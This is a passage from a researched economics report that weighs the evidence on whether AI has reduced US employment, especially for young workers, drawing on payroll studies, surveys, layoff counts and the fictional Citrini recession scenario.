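The share of graduates is the biggest problem for the Stanford result. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. Each row holds a different feature of the occupations constant. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

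| Held constant | Gap in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

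Controlling for degrees halves the gap in young employment between the most and least exposed jobs, and the remainder could be chance. Graduates' jobs may be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case controlling for degrees removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. One result that favours AI as a cause is that, in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones.

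Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (January 2026, revised October 2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, think interest rates are a better explanation. They used unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. Programmers and office staff are normally much less likely to claim than builders. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, roughly in line with the rise in the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Without interest rates in the model, ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large effect on exposed occupations, but the effect disappeared when they were included.

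They also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated in 2021 or later entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had. This gap, too, opened before late 2022. Graduates whose courses covered more material that language models handle well found work faster after ChatGPT's release, and those who entered highly exposed occupations started on higher pay. If AI had made such knowledge worthless, the opposite should have happened.

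Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that occupations exposed to AI are generally less sensitive to interest rates, since construction is very sensitive to them and barely exposed to AI. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. Their argument from timing is better. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The end of a pandemic boom would explain the first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by November 2022. The other 17 came later, and the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to decline.

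The two sides also measure partly different groups of people. Someone who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues' claims data leave out most of the graduates whom the Stanford study is about. Their LinkedIn data do cover new graduates, but only for jobs that started by December 2024. Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom probably explain much of the early deterioration, but they do not explain the widening since the middle of 2025 well.

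Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, that they do not regard their paper, or any single study, as definitive.

### Whether the gap appears in other data

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the national gap may be smaller than in its payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed in the payroll sample, but by only 2 points in the survey, a difference that could be due to chance. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the discrepancy.

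The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll sample and 21 in the survey. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows employment of young workers growing faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. The fall in hiring therefore looks real in the industries where people most expect AI to have an effect, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

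Chandar, one of the three Stanford researchers, had earlier looked for an effect in the monthly household survey that produces the unemployment rate. He found little difference overall between more and less exposed occupations. But that survey covers only 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month, while the payroll sample includes 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 alone. Chandar (2025) writes in *AI and Labor Markets* that the payroll results persuaded him that AI may have contributed meaningfully to the slowdown in entry-level hiring, though he still thought AI's effect on total employment was small.

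*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Peter McCrory and a co-author at Anthropic, uses the household survey and reports no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. The method can detect a difference of about one percentage point, according to *Labor market impacts*, a summary of the same work, so a doubling of unemployment from 3 to 6 percent in the most exposed quarter would be obvious. The paper also reports a 14 percent fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in the most exposed occupations, a barely significant result. In July 2026 McCrory still saw no significant effect on the US labour market. Anthropic sells AI, but its chief executive has been warning of rising unemployment, so the findings don't seem to reflect a company position.

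In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in household survey data for June to August 2026, when firms were using AI more widely than ever. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. This is the most recent evidence against a large effect. It does not rule out the Stanford result, because graduates who settle for other jobs are not unemployed.

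The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations across the whole economy. It measures the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of an earlier month. According to Datamation (2025), a technology news site, Martha Gimbel and her co-authors found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the acceleration began before AI was widespread. They found no clear relation between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. Brookings finds that the mix has changed since ChatGPT's release at a pace similar to that of the years after 1984, when computers spread through offices, and after 1996, when the internet did. A measure of the whole economy would hardly register a change confined to the youngest workers, so the Yale result is mainly evidence against large, general displacement.

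The Danish evidence is the strongest on the sceptical side because it includes data on who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use to government records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and many workers reported benefits, but two years after the release of ChatGPT, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported the same for early-career jobs and for the workplaces that had invested most in chatbots.

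Chandar contrasts this with work by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, who found that US firms cut junior employment after they began to use AI. He suggests that the difference may come from labour market institutions, the way each team identified firms that use AI, or the teams' statistical methods. Timing also matters, because the Danish result describes the end of 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and AI agents could not yet carry out long office tasks.

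### Jobs that change instead of disappearing

Employers can respond to AI by changing the tasks in a job. A fixed exposure score for each occupation doesn't capture this, because a paralegal who now checks contracts instead of drafting them is still a paralegal. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, therefore measured the exposure of individual job advertisements. They sampled 9.4 million US advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and used a language model to list the tasks in each and assess which ones AI could speed up substantially.

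Average exposure can fall because firms advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they change what those jobs involve. Suppose an insurer places 50 advertisements for claims analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and 50 for nurses who visit claimants, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.4. A year later it advertises for 40 analysts and 60 nurses, and has rewritten the analyst's job so that its exposure is 0.5. The average is now 0.32. The shift towards nurses alone would have lowered it by 0.04, and the rewriting alone by 0.05. The two add up to 0.09, which is 0.01 more than the actual fall, because the rewriting now affects 40 analyst jobs instead of 50. Economists report this difference separately as an interaction.

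Wang and her co-authors found that the average exposure of US job advertisements to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52 percent of the decline came from firms advertising a different mix of jobs, 39.5 percent from changes in the tasks of similar jobs, and the rest from the interaction between the two. Among senior jobs, the change in the mix accounted for 71 percent of the decline. Among junior jobs, both the mix and the tasks changed.

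This is useful evidence that firms have begun the reorganisation needed before AI could replace many workers. It is weaker evidence that AI is the cause. High interest rates could also lead firms to advertise for fewer analysts, but would not obviously lead firms to redefine the job. Advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring, because AI makes them so easy to write that some employers may post jobs they have little intention of filling.

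### Pay

*AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, a 2025 paper by José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín, argues that counting jobs misses the effect of AI because employers are responding by paying less. Most of the evidence in the studies above suggests otherwise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of base salaries between more and less exposed occupations, at any age. The Danish records, which follow people from one job to the next, show that any average loss of earnings was no more than 2 percent. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reported in February 2026 that wages were rising in exposed occupations that reward experience, even though employment in the most exposed tenth of industries had fallen by 1 percent since late 2022.

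Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise, however. Suppose a firm has ten juniors on 60,000 dollars and ten seniors on 100,000, an average of 80,000. If it stops hiring and the number of juniors falls to five, the average rises to almost 87,000. To avoid this problem, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer. These workers' real base pay had grown more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment and was not specific to the young. Among young people starting new jobs, pay was not clearly related to exposure.

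Base salary leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in finance and software. Employers also rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, so pay may respond to AI years after hiring does. In theory, AI could raise or lower wages. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that when technology takes over the simple parts of a job, fewer people may do it but they earn more, whereas when it takes over the expert parts, wages may fall.

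### Why a large fall barely moves the unemployment rate

A fall of 19 percent is compatible with an unemployment rate near 4 percent because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the payroll sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The table applies these shares to the 163.6 million Americans who had a job in October 2026. It overstates the national effect because ADP's clients have a larger share of their workers in exposed occupations than the average employer.

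| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| People with a job | 163.6 million |
| Aged 22 to 25 (7.4 percent) | 12.1 million |
| In the two most exposed fifths (57 percent) | 6.9 million |
| Missing jobs, at a shortfall of 19 percent | 1.3 million |
| Added to the unemployment rate if all 1.3 million are looking for work | 0.8 points |
| Added if a quarter of them are | 0.2 points |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only 1.9 percent. The decline in exposed occupations lowered the total by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other occupations raised it by about 4.

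Goldman Sachs reached a similar figure for workers of all ages. In April 2026 it estimated that AI was eliminating about 25,000 US jobs a month by substituting for workers and adding about 9,000. The net loss of 16,000 a month had raised the unemployment rate by about 0.1 points, or roughly 170,000 people. That equals eleven months of net losses if none of those affected finds other work. The 25,000 jobs eliminated each month are less than 2 percent of the layoffs and discharges in a normal month, and a fifth of the monthly losses that would displace 15 million workers in ten years.

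An effect this small is compatible with the studies that find none. If the most exposed quarter of occupations holds a quarter of the labour force, the one-percentage-point difference that Anthropic's economists can detect amounts to about 430,000 people. Goldman Sachs' 170,000 would be too few to detect even if all of them came from those occupations.

### Jobs that the comparisons miss

All the comparisons between occupations measure how employment in exposed jobs changes relative to unexposed jobs, so they cannot show the effect of AI on total employment. Any effect that is equal in both groups cancels out. If spending on data centres raises employment in all occupations by 1 percent, or displaced office workers spend less and restaurants lay off waiters, the estimated gap between programmers and mechanics may hardly change.

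Workers who switch occupation cause a further problem because they are counted on both sides of the comparison. Suppose 570 young workers are in exposed occupations and 430 are in others. If AI leads 50 would-be programmers to become care workers, exposed employment falls to 520 and other employment rises to 480. The Stanford calculation then gives a shortfall of 18 percent, although nobody is out of work. There is some evidence that such switching has not happened on a large scale. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in less exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, which is within the range for older workers in the same occupations. It should have grown faster if displaced beginners had moved into those jobs in large numbers.

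The studies may also miss new jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Menaka Hampole and co-authors, who found that firms using AI grew enough to offset much of the decline in their exposed occupations, and Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, who found that employment rose in the US industries most exposed to AI. Both findings are compatible with young programmers struggling, because a growing software company may hire salespeople and technicians. Entirely new occupations have no exposure score, and the ADP sample leaves out start-ups because it includes only firms that have been clients for years.

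The studies also cover only an expansion, because the United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared. They can show whether AI is reducing employment while sales are growing, but not whether firms are waiting for a recession to cut jobs. A similar study of office computers in the late 1990s could reasonably have found little harm to employment, shortly before routine jobs fell sharply in the 2001 recession.

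## 2025 to 2026: what firms did with AI, and the layoffs blamed on it

A recession can push a firm to replace staff with AI only if the firm already uses AI, and most US businesses report that they don't. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cites the Census Bureau's latest estimate that 25.0 percent of establishments use AI, though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Lichtenberg writes that "another" 28.2 percent expect to use AI within six months. The 28.2 percent more likely includes present users, because the matching forecast six months earlier works out at 22.7 percent.

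### Why adoption estimates differ

Surveys of executives find much higher AI use than the Census Bureau does. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 78 percent of the American firms used AI, compared with the Census Bureau's figure of 18 percent at the time.

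*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) explains some of the gap. The Census figure of 18 percent counts a two-person shop and a national bank equally, and it rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The surveys also cover different technologies. Yotzov and colleagues included robotics and older kinds of machine learning, and only 41 percent of their firms used language models to write text.

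Neither figure measures how much firms use AI. The executives in Yotzov's survey used it themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent did not use it at all. Of those executives, 89 percent saw no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, who on average believed that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. But the changes in revenue and staffing they attributed to AI implied smaller gains, about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4 percent elsewhere. Gains that small can't have added much to profits so far.

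### Slow adoption and scarce computing capacity

Slow adoption delays job losses regardless of the government's budget. Suppose Congress cut the deficit sharply and sales fell. An insurer that already handles claims with AI could dismiss the clerks it no longer needs. An insurer that had never used AI could also dismiss clerks, but it couldn't replace them with AI until it had bought the software, connected it to its records and trained the remaining staff. The incentive to postpone cuts until a recession therefore applies only to firms that already use AI well enough to replace workers.

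Baslandze and colleagues asked firms that had not invested in AI why they hadn't. About 42 percent thought the technology was too immature, and 36 percent said their workforce was not trained to use it. Better models have probably weakened the first objection since the survey closed in January 2026, but they do not supply the missing training.

The Census share of businesses using AI has risen by about 7 points in a little under a year. At 7 points a year, half of US businesses would be using AI by the middle of 2030, just after the period covered by Amodei's forecast. That projection overstates the delay for workers, because large employers are further along in adopting AI. More than half of establishments with over 250 employees expect to be using it within six months.

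In a column, Conor Sen gave limited computing capacity as another reason to expect AI layoffs to come late. AI runs on chips in data centres, which take time to build. If doing one office worker's job kept one chip busy, and the industry could spare 2 million chips for such work next year, employers could replace at most 2 million people, even if the software were excellent and their sales weak. Providers would ration the chips by raising prices or limiting use, and the work worth most to customers would come first. A recession would not raise that limit, and would lower it if companies stopped building data centres. Companies are still building, and Lichtenberg reports that AI-related capital spending will exceed 1 trillion dollars worldwide in 2026.

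Limited computing capacity has probably not held back many layoffs yet. If it were the main obstacle, AI should cost nearly as much as the labour it replaces, but available estimates put it at 3 to 30 cents per dollar of labour. Capacity matters more for future layoffs, because an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses much more computing than a chatbot answering a question.

### Counting the layoffs blamed on AI

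The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers announce and records the reasons they give. The table combines totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, with AI figures from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) and *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

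| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| of which May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August to October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Challenger has counted 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI so far in 2026, and 214,218 since 2023. Goldman Sachs separately counted 208,000 layoffs in which a company named AI as the reason between May 2023 and October 2026, about 15,000 more than Challenger's total to the end of October. The two counts nearly agree for October alone, with about 1,200 from Goldman and 1,265 from Challenger.

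Much of November's jump came from Procter & Gamble, the Cincinnati consumer goods maker, which said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. If Procter & Gamble accounts for about 15,000 of these cuts and spreads them evenly to the end of 2030, it will cut roughly 300 jobs a month. It may not need to dismiss many people. Shrinking by 20 to 30 percent in four years means losing 5 to 9 percent of staff a year, which a company with 10 percent annual turnover can do by leaving posts empty.

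The insurers' job cuts are harder to attribute to causes other than AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most Challenger has ever recorded for the industry and slightly more than in November 2008. Allstate, one of the largest insurers, cited AI as a factor. Insurance involves a lot of office work that is exposed to AI, and unlike in 2008, there was no financial crisis.

These numbers are small compared with ordinary layoffs. A normal month has 1.6 million layoffs and discharges. November's AI total was 1.3 percent of that, and the entire Challenger count since 2023 equals about four days of ordinary layoffs.

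Most layoffs, however, are never announced. The 692,510 cuts announced between January and November equal only about 4 percent of the layoffs and discharges in an average eleven months, because small employers rarely announce theirs. If AI were behind 21 percent of all layoffs, as it is of announced cuts this year, about 330,000 people would be losing their jobs to it every month. That is very unlikely because total layoffs have stayed low, so layoffs for every other reason would have had to fall by the same amount. AI's share is probably higher among announced cuts because the large companies that make announcements are probably also the ones that use AI most.

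### AI washing

Employers choose the reasons that Challenger records, and nobody checks them. Some employers may be AI washing, which means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. In January 2026, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected that some firms "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*). Blaming AI impresses investors more than admitting to weak sales or to hiring too many people. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, says that many of the announcements, when read closely, only express a hope that AI will cover the work.

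The swings in Challenger's figures support the suspicion. The cuts blamed on AI fell by 97 percent between May and October, too large a drop to be explained by a change in AI's ability to replace workers. Total announced cuts fell by only 55 percent, and employers began to cite market and economic conditions instead. Some of the swing is chance, because a few large announcements can move the monthly figure a long way, but employers' explanations still seem to have changed faster than their use of AI.

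Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and in January it was slowing. That was a reasonable test, but recent data fit less well with Oxford's view that AI is not replacing workers on a large scale. Output grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026 while firms hired very few people. Another two or three quarters like that would make Oxford's view hard to defend.

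The supposed motive for AI washing is also doubtful, because investors do not seem to reward it. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that Goldman's analysts matched recent layoff announcements with share prices. Most of the recent increase in announcements came from companies that gave benign reasons, such as restructuring around automation, and their shares fell by 2 percent on average. Investors had usually welcomed such layoffs in the past, and in late 2025 Art Papas of Bullhorn still assumed that they did.

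This weakens the claim that blaming AI lifts a company's share price, but it does not rule out AI washing. Executives may expect a rise that no longer happens, and the shares might have fallen further if the companies had admitted to poor sales. Goldman's explanation is that investors don't believe the companies. Those announcing layoffs had faster growth in debt, interest costs and capital spending than others in their industry, and slower growth in profits.

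The rising capital spending fits Sen's observation that some companies cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. A company that cuts staff to pay for AI can truthfully name AI as the reason for its layoffs.

Companies can also overestimate what AI can do. Klarna, a payments company, had frozen hiring because of AI and boasted that the technology could replace human workers. In May 2025 the company began hiring again so that customers could always speak to a person.

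### What executives expect

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than 90 percent of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. The average effect was close to zero, with a loss of 0.09 percent in the United States and a gain of 0.32 percent in Australia.

Executives expect AI to have a larger effect on jobs over the next three years. Although 63 percent still foresee no effect, 18 percent expect their firms to lose up to 5 percent of jobs and 8 percent expect them to lose more. On average, executives expect employment to fall by 0.7 percent across the four countries and 1.2 percent in the United States. The US decline would be about 2 million jobs, or 55,000 a month, which is less than half the rate needed for AI to displace 15 million workers in ten years.

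The average fall of 0.7 percent is a rough estimate because executives chose between ranges, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every loss above 5 percent as 7.5 percent. If those cuts turned out to average 15 percent, the overall fall would be about 1.3 percent. The survey also leaves out firms that do not exist yet, which may hire people, and any jobs that AI creates by making customers richer.

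These executives have a good record of forecasting their own sales and employment a year ahead. It is less clear that they can forecast the effects of a technology they use for an hour and a half a week. In Britain, the job loss they expect from AI over three years grew from 0.8 to 1.4 percent within a year. American employees, by contrast, expect AI to add 0.5 percent to jobs at their firms.

Baslandze and colleagues asked different questions and got a similar figure. The finance executives they surveyed expected AI to reduce US employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, with large companies cutting jobs and small ones adding a few. They expected routine clerical work's share of jobs to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years.

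The consulting firm Mercer surveyed 825 senior executives and 1,650 heads of human resources, and 99 percent of the executives expected AI to cause "at least some headcount reduction" within two years, according to Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026*. NDTV concluded that almost every employer is planning cuts, but a company of 20,000 that expects to lose three payroll clerks would be included in the 99 percent. Yotzov and colleagues asked instead about the effect on total employment, where clerks lost and engineers gained cancel out, and only 26 percent expected a fall. Mercer's figure is therefore almost no evidence about the number of jobs. Its finding that 98 percent are planning to change the design of their organisation in the next two years is more useful, because that has to happen before large cuts.

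### Three cents for a dollar of labour

Unlike surveys of executives' beliefs, payment records show what firms did. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses and employs Stevens. The study follows firms that were buying work through freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT appeared, and compares those that relied heavily on freelancers with those that used them little.

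By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the share of their spending going to freelance marketplaces by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users, and had raised the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent about 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers. The figure for the next heaviest users was 30 cents, and he thinks the true figure is between the two.

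A firm that stops paying freelancers may have finished the project or given the work to its own staff, so the study doesn't show that AI does a dollar's worth of work for 3 cents. The study also leaves out spending on AI from Google and Microsoft, and the wages of the engineers who set the systems up. Stevens sorted firms by their use of freelancers in one quarter of 2022. Some of the heaviest users that quarter were in the middle of a big project, and their spending would have dropped afterwards even without AI.

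The rate of 3 cents of AI spending per dollar of labour replaced cannot be scaled up to the whole economy. By late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 2.85 percent of the sampled firms' spending through Ramp. If every 3 cents of that had replaced a dollar of labour, the labour replaced would have been worth 95 percent of everything the firms bought through Ramp. But their spending on freelance marketplaces fell by only about half a percentage point, from 0.66 to 0.14 percent of the total. Nearly all the AI spending must have replaced something other than marketplace freelancers, or added to what the firms already did.

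Freelancers are also unusually easy to replace. They take on separate, well-defined jobs such as translating a brochure, and a client can drop them without giving notice or paying severance. An employee does many tasks, some of which AI cannot do. Stevens makes no claim about total employment and points out that demand for people who install and maintain AI could grow faster than other work disappears.

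In a follow-up that looked at employees, Kharazian and colleagues matched the same Ramp payment data to online career profiles for 21,559 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. In the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had about 10 percent more staff than firms that adopted later, and 12 percent more in entry-level jobs. Lighter users showed no clear change.

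The companies that use AI most are adding workers, which is the best firm-level evidence against the forecasts. If slow adoption were the only thing preventing mass layoffs, these companies should be cutting jobs by now. The evidence is not conclusive, because growing companies buy more of everything, including AI. Kharazian and colleagues report that adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms, and comparing them with later adopters removes only some of that difference. The gains were concentrated in the information industry. A software company that grows by taking customers from a rival may also lead to job losses at the rival, and the study would not link those losses to the company's growth.

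### Dismissals, hiring freezes and attrition

A firm that dismisses 50 people adds 50 to the official layoff figures and perhaps to Challenger's, but it adds nothing to either if it sheds those jobs through attrition or a hiring freeze. Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's count of 208,000 also leaves out attrition and hiring freezes.

The evidence points mainly to reduced hiring. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce how they would do it, and the firms planned to make about two-thirds of the reduction by hiring fewer people. That was a small group describing its plans, but the Stanford payroll study found the same pattern in what firms had already done. There was a shortfall of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and departures had not increased.

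*What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an analysis by Ronnie Walker, a Goldman Sachs economist, of what nearly all the S&P 500 companies said when reporting their third-quarter results for 2025. Companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut their job openings more sharply that year than the others. But Walker found no relationship between exposure to AI and jobs in the economy as a whole.

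Tariffs complicate the finding, because Walker also found unusually large cuts in openings at the companies that talked most about tariffs. Some of them planned to cover the cost of tariffs by hiring less and investing in AI. Tariffs prompted the cuts at those companies, and many of the openings would have disappeared even without AI.

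## February to July 2026: could AI layoffs cause a slump, and could governments prevent it?

Firms might cut jobs because of a recession, but layoffs could also cause one, because people who lose their jobs spend less. Government deficits would replace some of that lost spending, and would also weaken firms' incentive to cut staff. Several economists modelled a recession caused by layoffs in 2026, shortly after a work of fiction about the idea had alarmed the stock market.

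### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah. The essay is a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. The preface presents this scenario as a neglected risk, not a forecast.

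In the memo, companies begin to replace office workers with AI early in 2026. Profits rise, and the companies spend them on more AI, which allows more layoffs. Laid-off workers spend less, so firms that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy AI to cut their own costs. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake". Output keeps growing in the official statistics, but Citrini calls it "ghost GDP" because machines buy no consumer goods.

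Office workers matter so much in the scenario because of what they spend. They hold half of US jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary (non-essential) spending, according to the essay's figures as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. In the scenario, dismissed professionals move into gig work and push down wages there. Some can no longer pay their mortgages, and software companies default on loans because their customers now write their own programs with AI. Banks that have lost money lend less, and spending falls again.

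The essay's timing proved wrong within months. MishTalk's *Fed’s Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*, a blog post that reprints long passages of the essay, includes an imagined October 2026 news report of fewer than 5.5 million job openings and about 1.7 unemployed people per opening. There were actually 7.7 million openings that October, and 0.9 unemployed people for each.

Investors nevertheless took the essay seriously. On Monday 23 February, the first trading day after it appeared, DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone all fell by at least 6 percent, and Uber, Mastercard and Visa by 4 percent or more. In Citrini's scenario, AI agents undercut businesses including food delivery and credit cards by comparing every price and avoiding card fees. IBM fell 13 percent, its worst day since 2000, but Anthropic had announced that day that its coding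 tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first AI sell-off partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

If investors thought a 38 percent crash had become 10 percentage points more likely, that alone would justify a drop of about 4 percent, so falls of this size do not mean that they expected the crisis.

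### Cheaper goods and new spending

Economists and traders replied quickly. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities accused Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics. The main criticism is that the scenario counts the fall in spending by dismissed workers but leaves out the rise in spending by other people.

Suppose an insurer dismisses 100 clerks who each earned and spent 60,000 dollars a year, or 6 million in total. AI now does their work for 600,000 dollars a year, saving the insurer 5.4 million. If competitors force it to pass the saving on in lower premiums, its customers have 5.4 million dollars more to spend, and the AI company's staff and suppliers have the other 600,000. Total spending has not changed, and the clerks can look for work wherever the money now goes. If the insurer keeps the saving and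 its owners spend only half of it, total spending falls by 2.7 million dollars.

"Ghost GDP" has the same weakness. GDP counts purchases plus unsold stock, so it cannot keep growing unless someone buys the output. In Citrini's story, technology companies are the buyers, spending 150 to 200 billion dollars a quarter on data centres and other equipment. That could support total spending for some time, but it would do little for businesses such as restaurants near empty offices.

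Cheap AI also strengthens the criticism. For every 100 dollars of wages that AI replaces, a firm has 30 dollars to pass on to customers if the AI costs 70 dollars, and 93 dollars if it costs 7. Households whose pay has fallen may then be able to buy as much as before. However, lower prices do not reduce what people owe, so a former lawyer with a fixed mortgage would still have to make the same payments.

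Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat offers farming as a precedent. Lichtenberg reports him as saying that farming's share of jobs fell from 30–40 percent to 2–5 percent while people and money moved to other uses. But farming's share of US jobs fell by only about 4 points a decade, and the Citrini scenario takes two years.

Whether AI layoffs cause a slump may depend on how much exposed workers cut their spending and how much more the people who gain from AI spend. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calibrates a model in which extra spending by investors and by workers who benefit from AI offsets about 86 percent of the cut in spending by exposed workers. Even if AI profits reached 10 percent of GDP, the remaining shortfall would be less than 0.04 percent of GDP. This result assumes that exposed workers cut their spending by only 2.5 cents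 for each dollar of AI profits. If they cut it by 25 cents and the offsetting gains stayed the same, the shortfall would be about 2.3 percent of GDP, enough for a recession.

The other simulation, *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), has AI systems and people compete for the same vacancies. AI ends up doing about a third of the work whether demand responds strongly or weakly to lower prices. But the extra unemployment ranges from 7.2 percentage points when demand responds weakly to almost nothing when it responds strongly. Most dismissed workers find jobs again. When AI costs almost as much as a person, firms stop dismissing workers, and all the job losses come from reduced hiring.

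The criticism therefore holds only if the savings reach people who will spend them. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* (2026), a column mostly sceptical of Citrini, concedes that AI could direct more income to the rich, who spend a smaller share of it than middle-class workers do.

### Why firms would not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might keep replacing workers even if mass layoffs would ruin their own customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the loss of that worker's spending is shared among all the firms the worker bought from. Economists call this side effect on other firms a demand externality.

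Their model has one industry of identical firms, in which either a worker or an AI system can do each task. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's products, and owners spend none. Dismissed workers recover some of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Each additional task is harder to hand over to AI, so integration costs rise.

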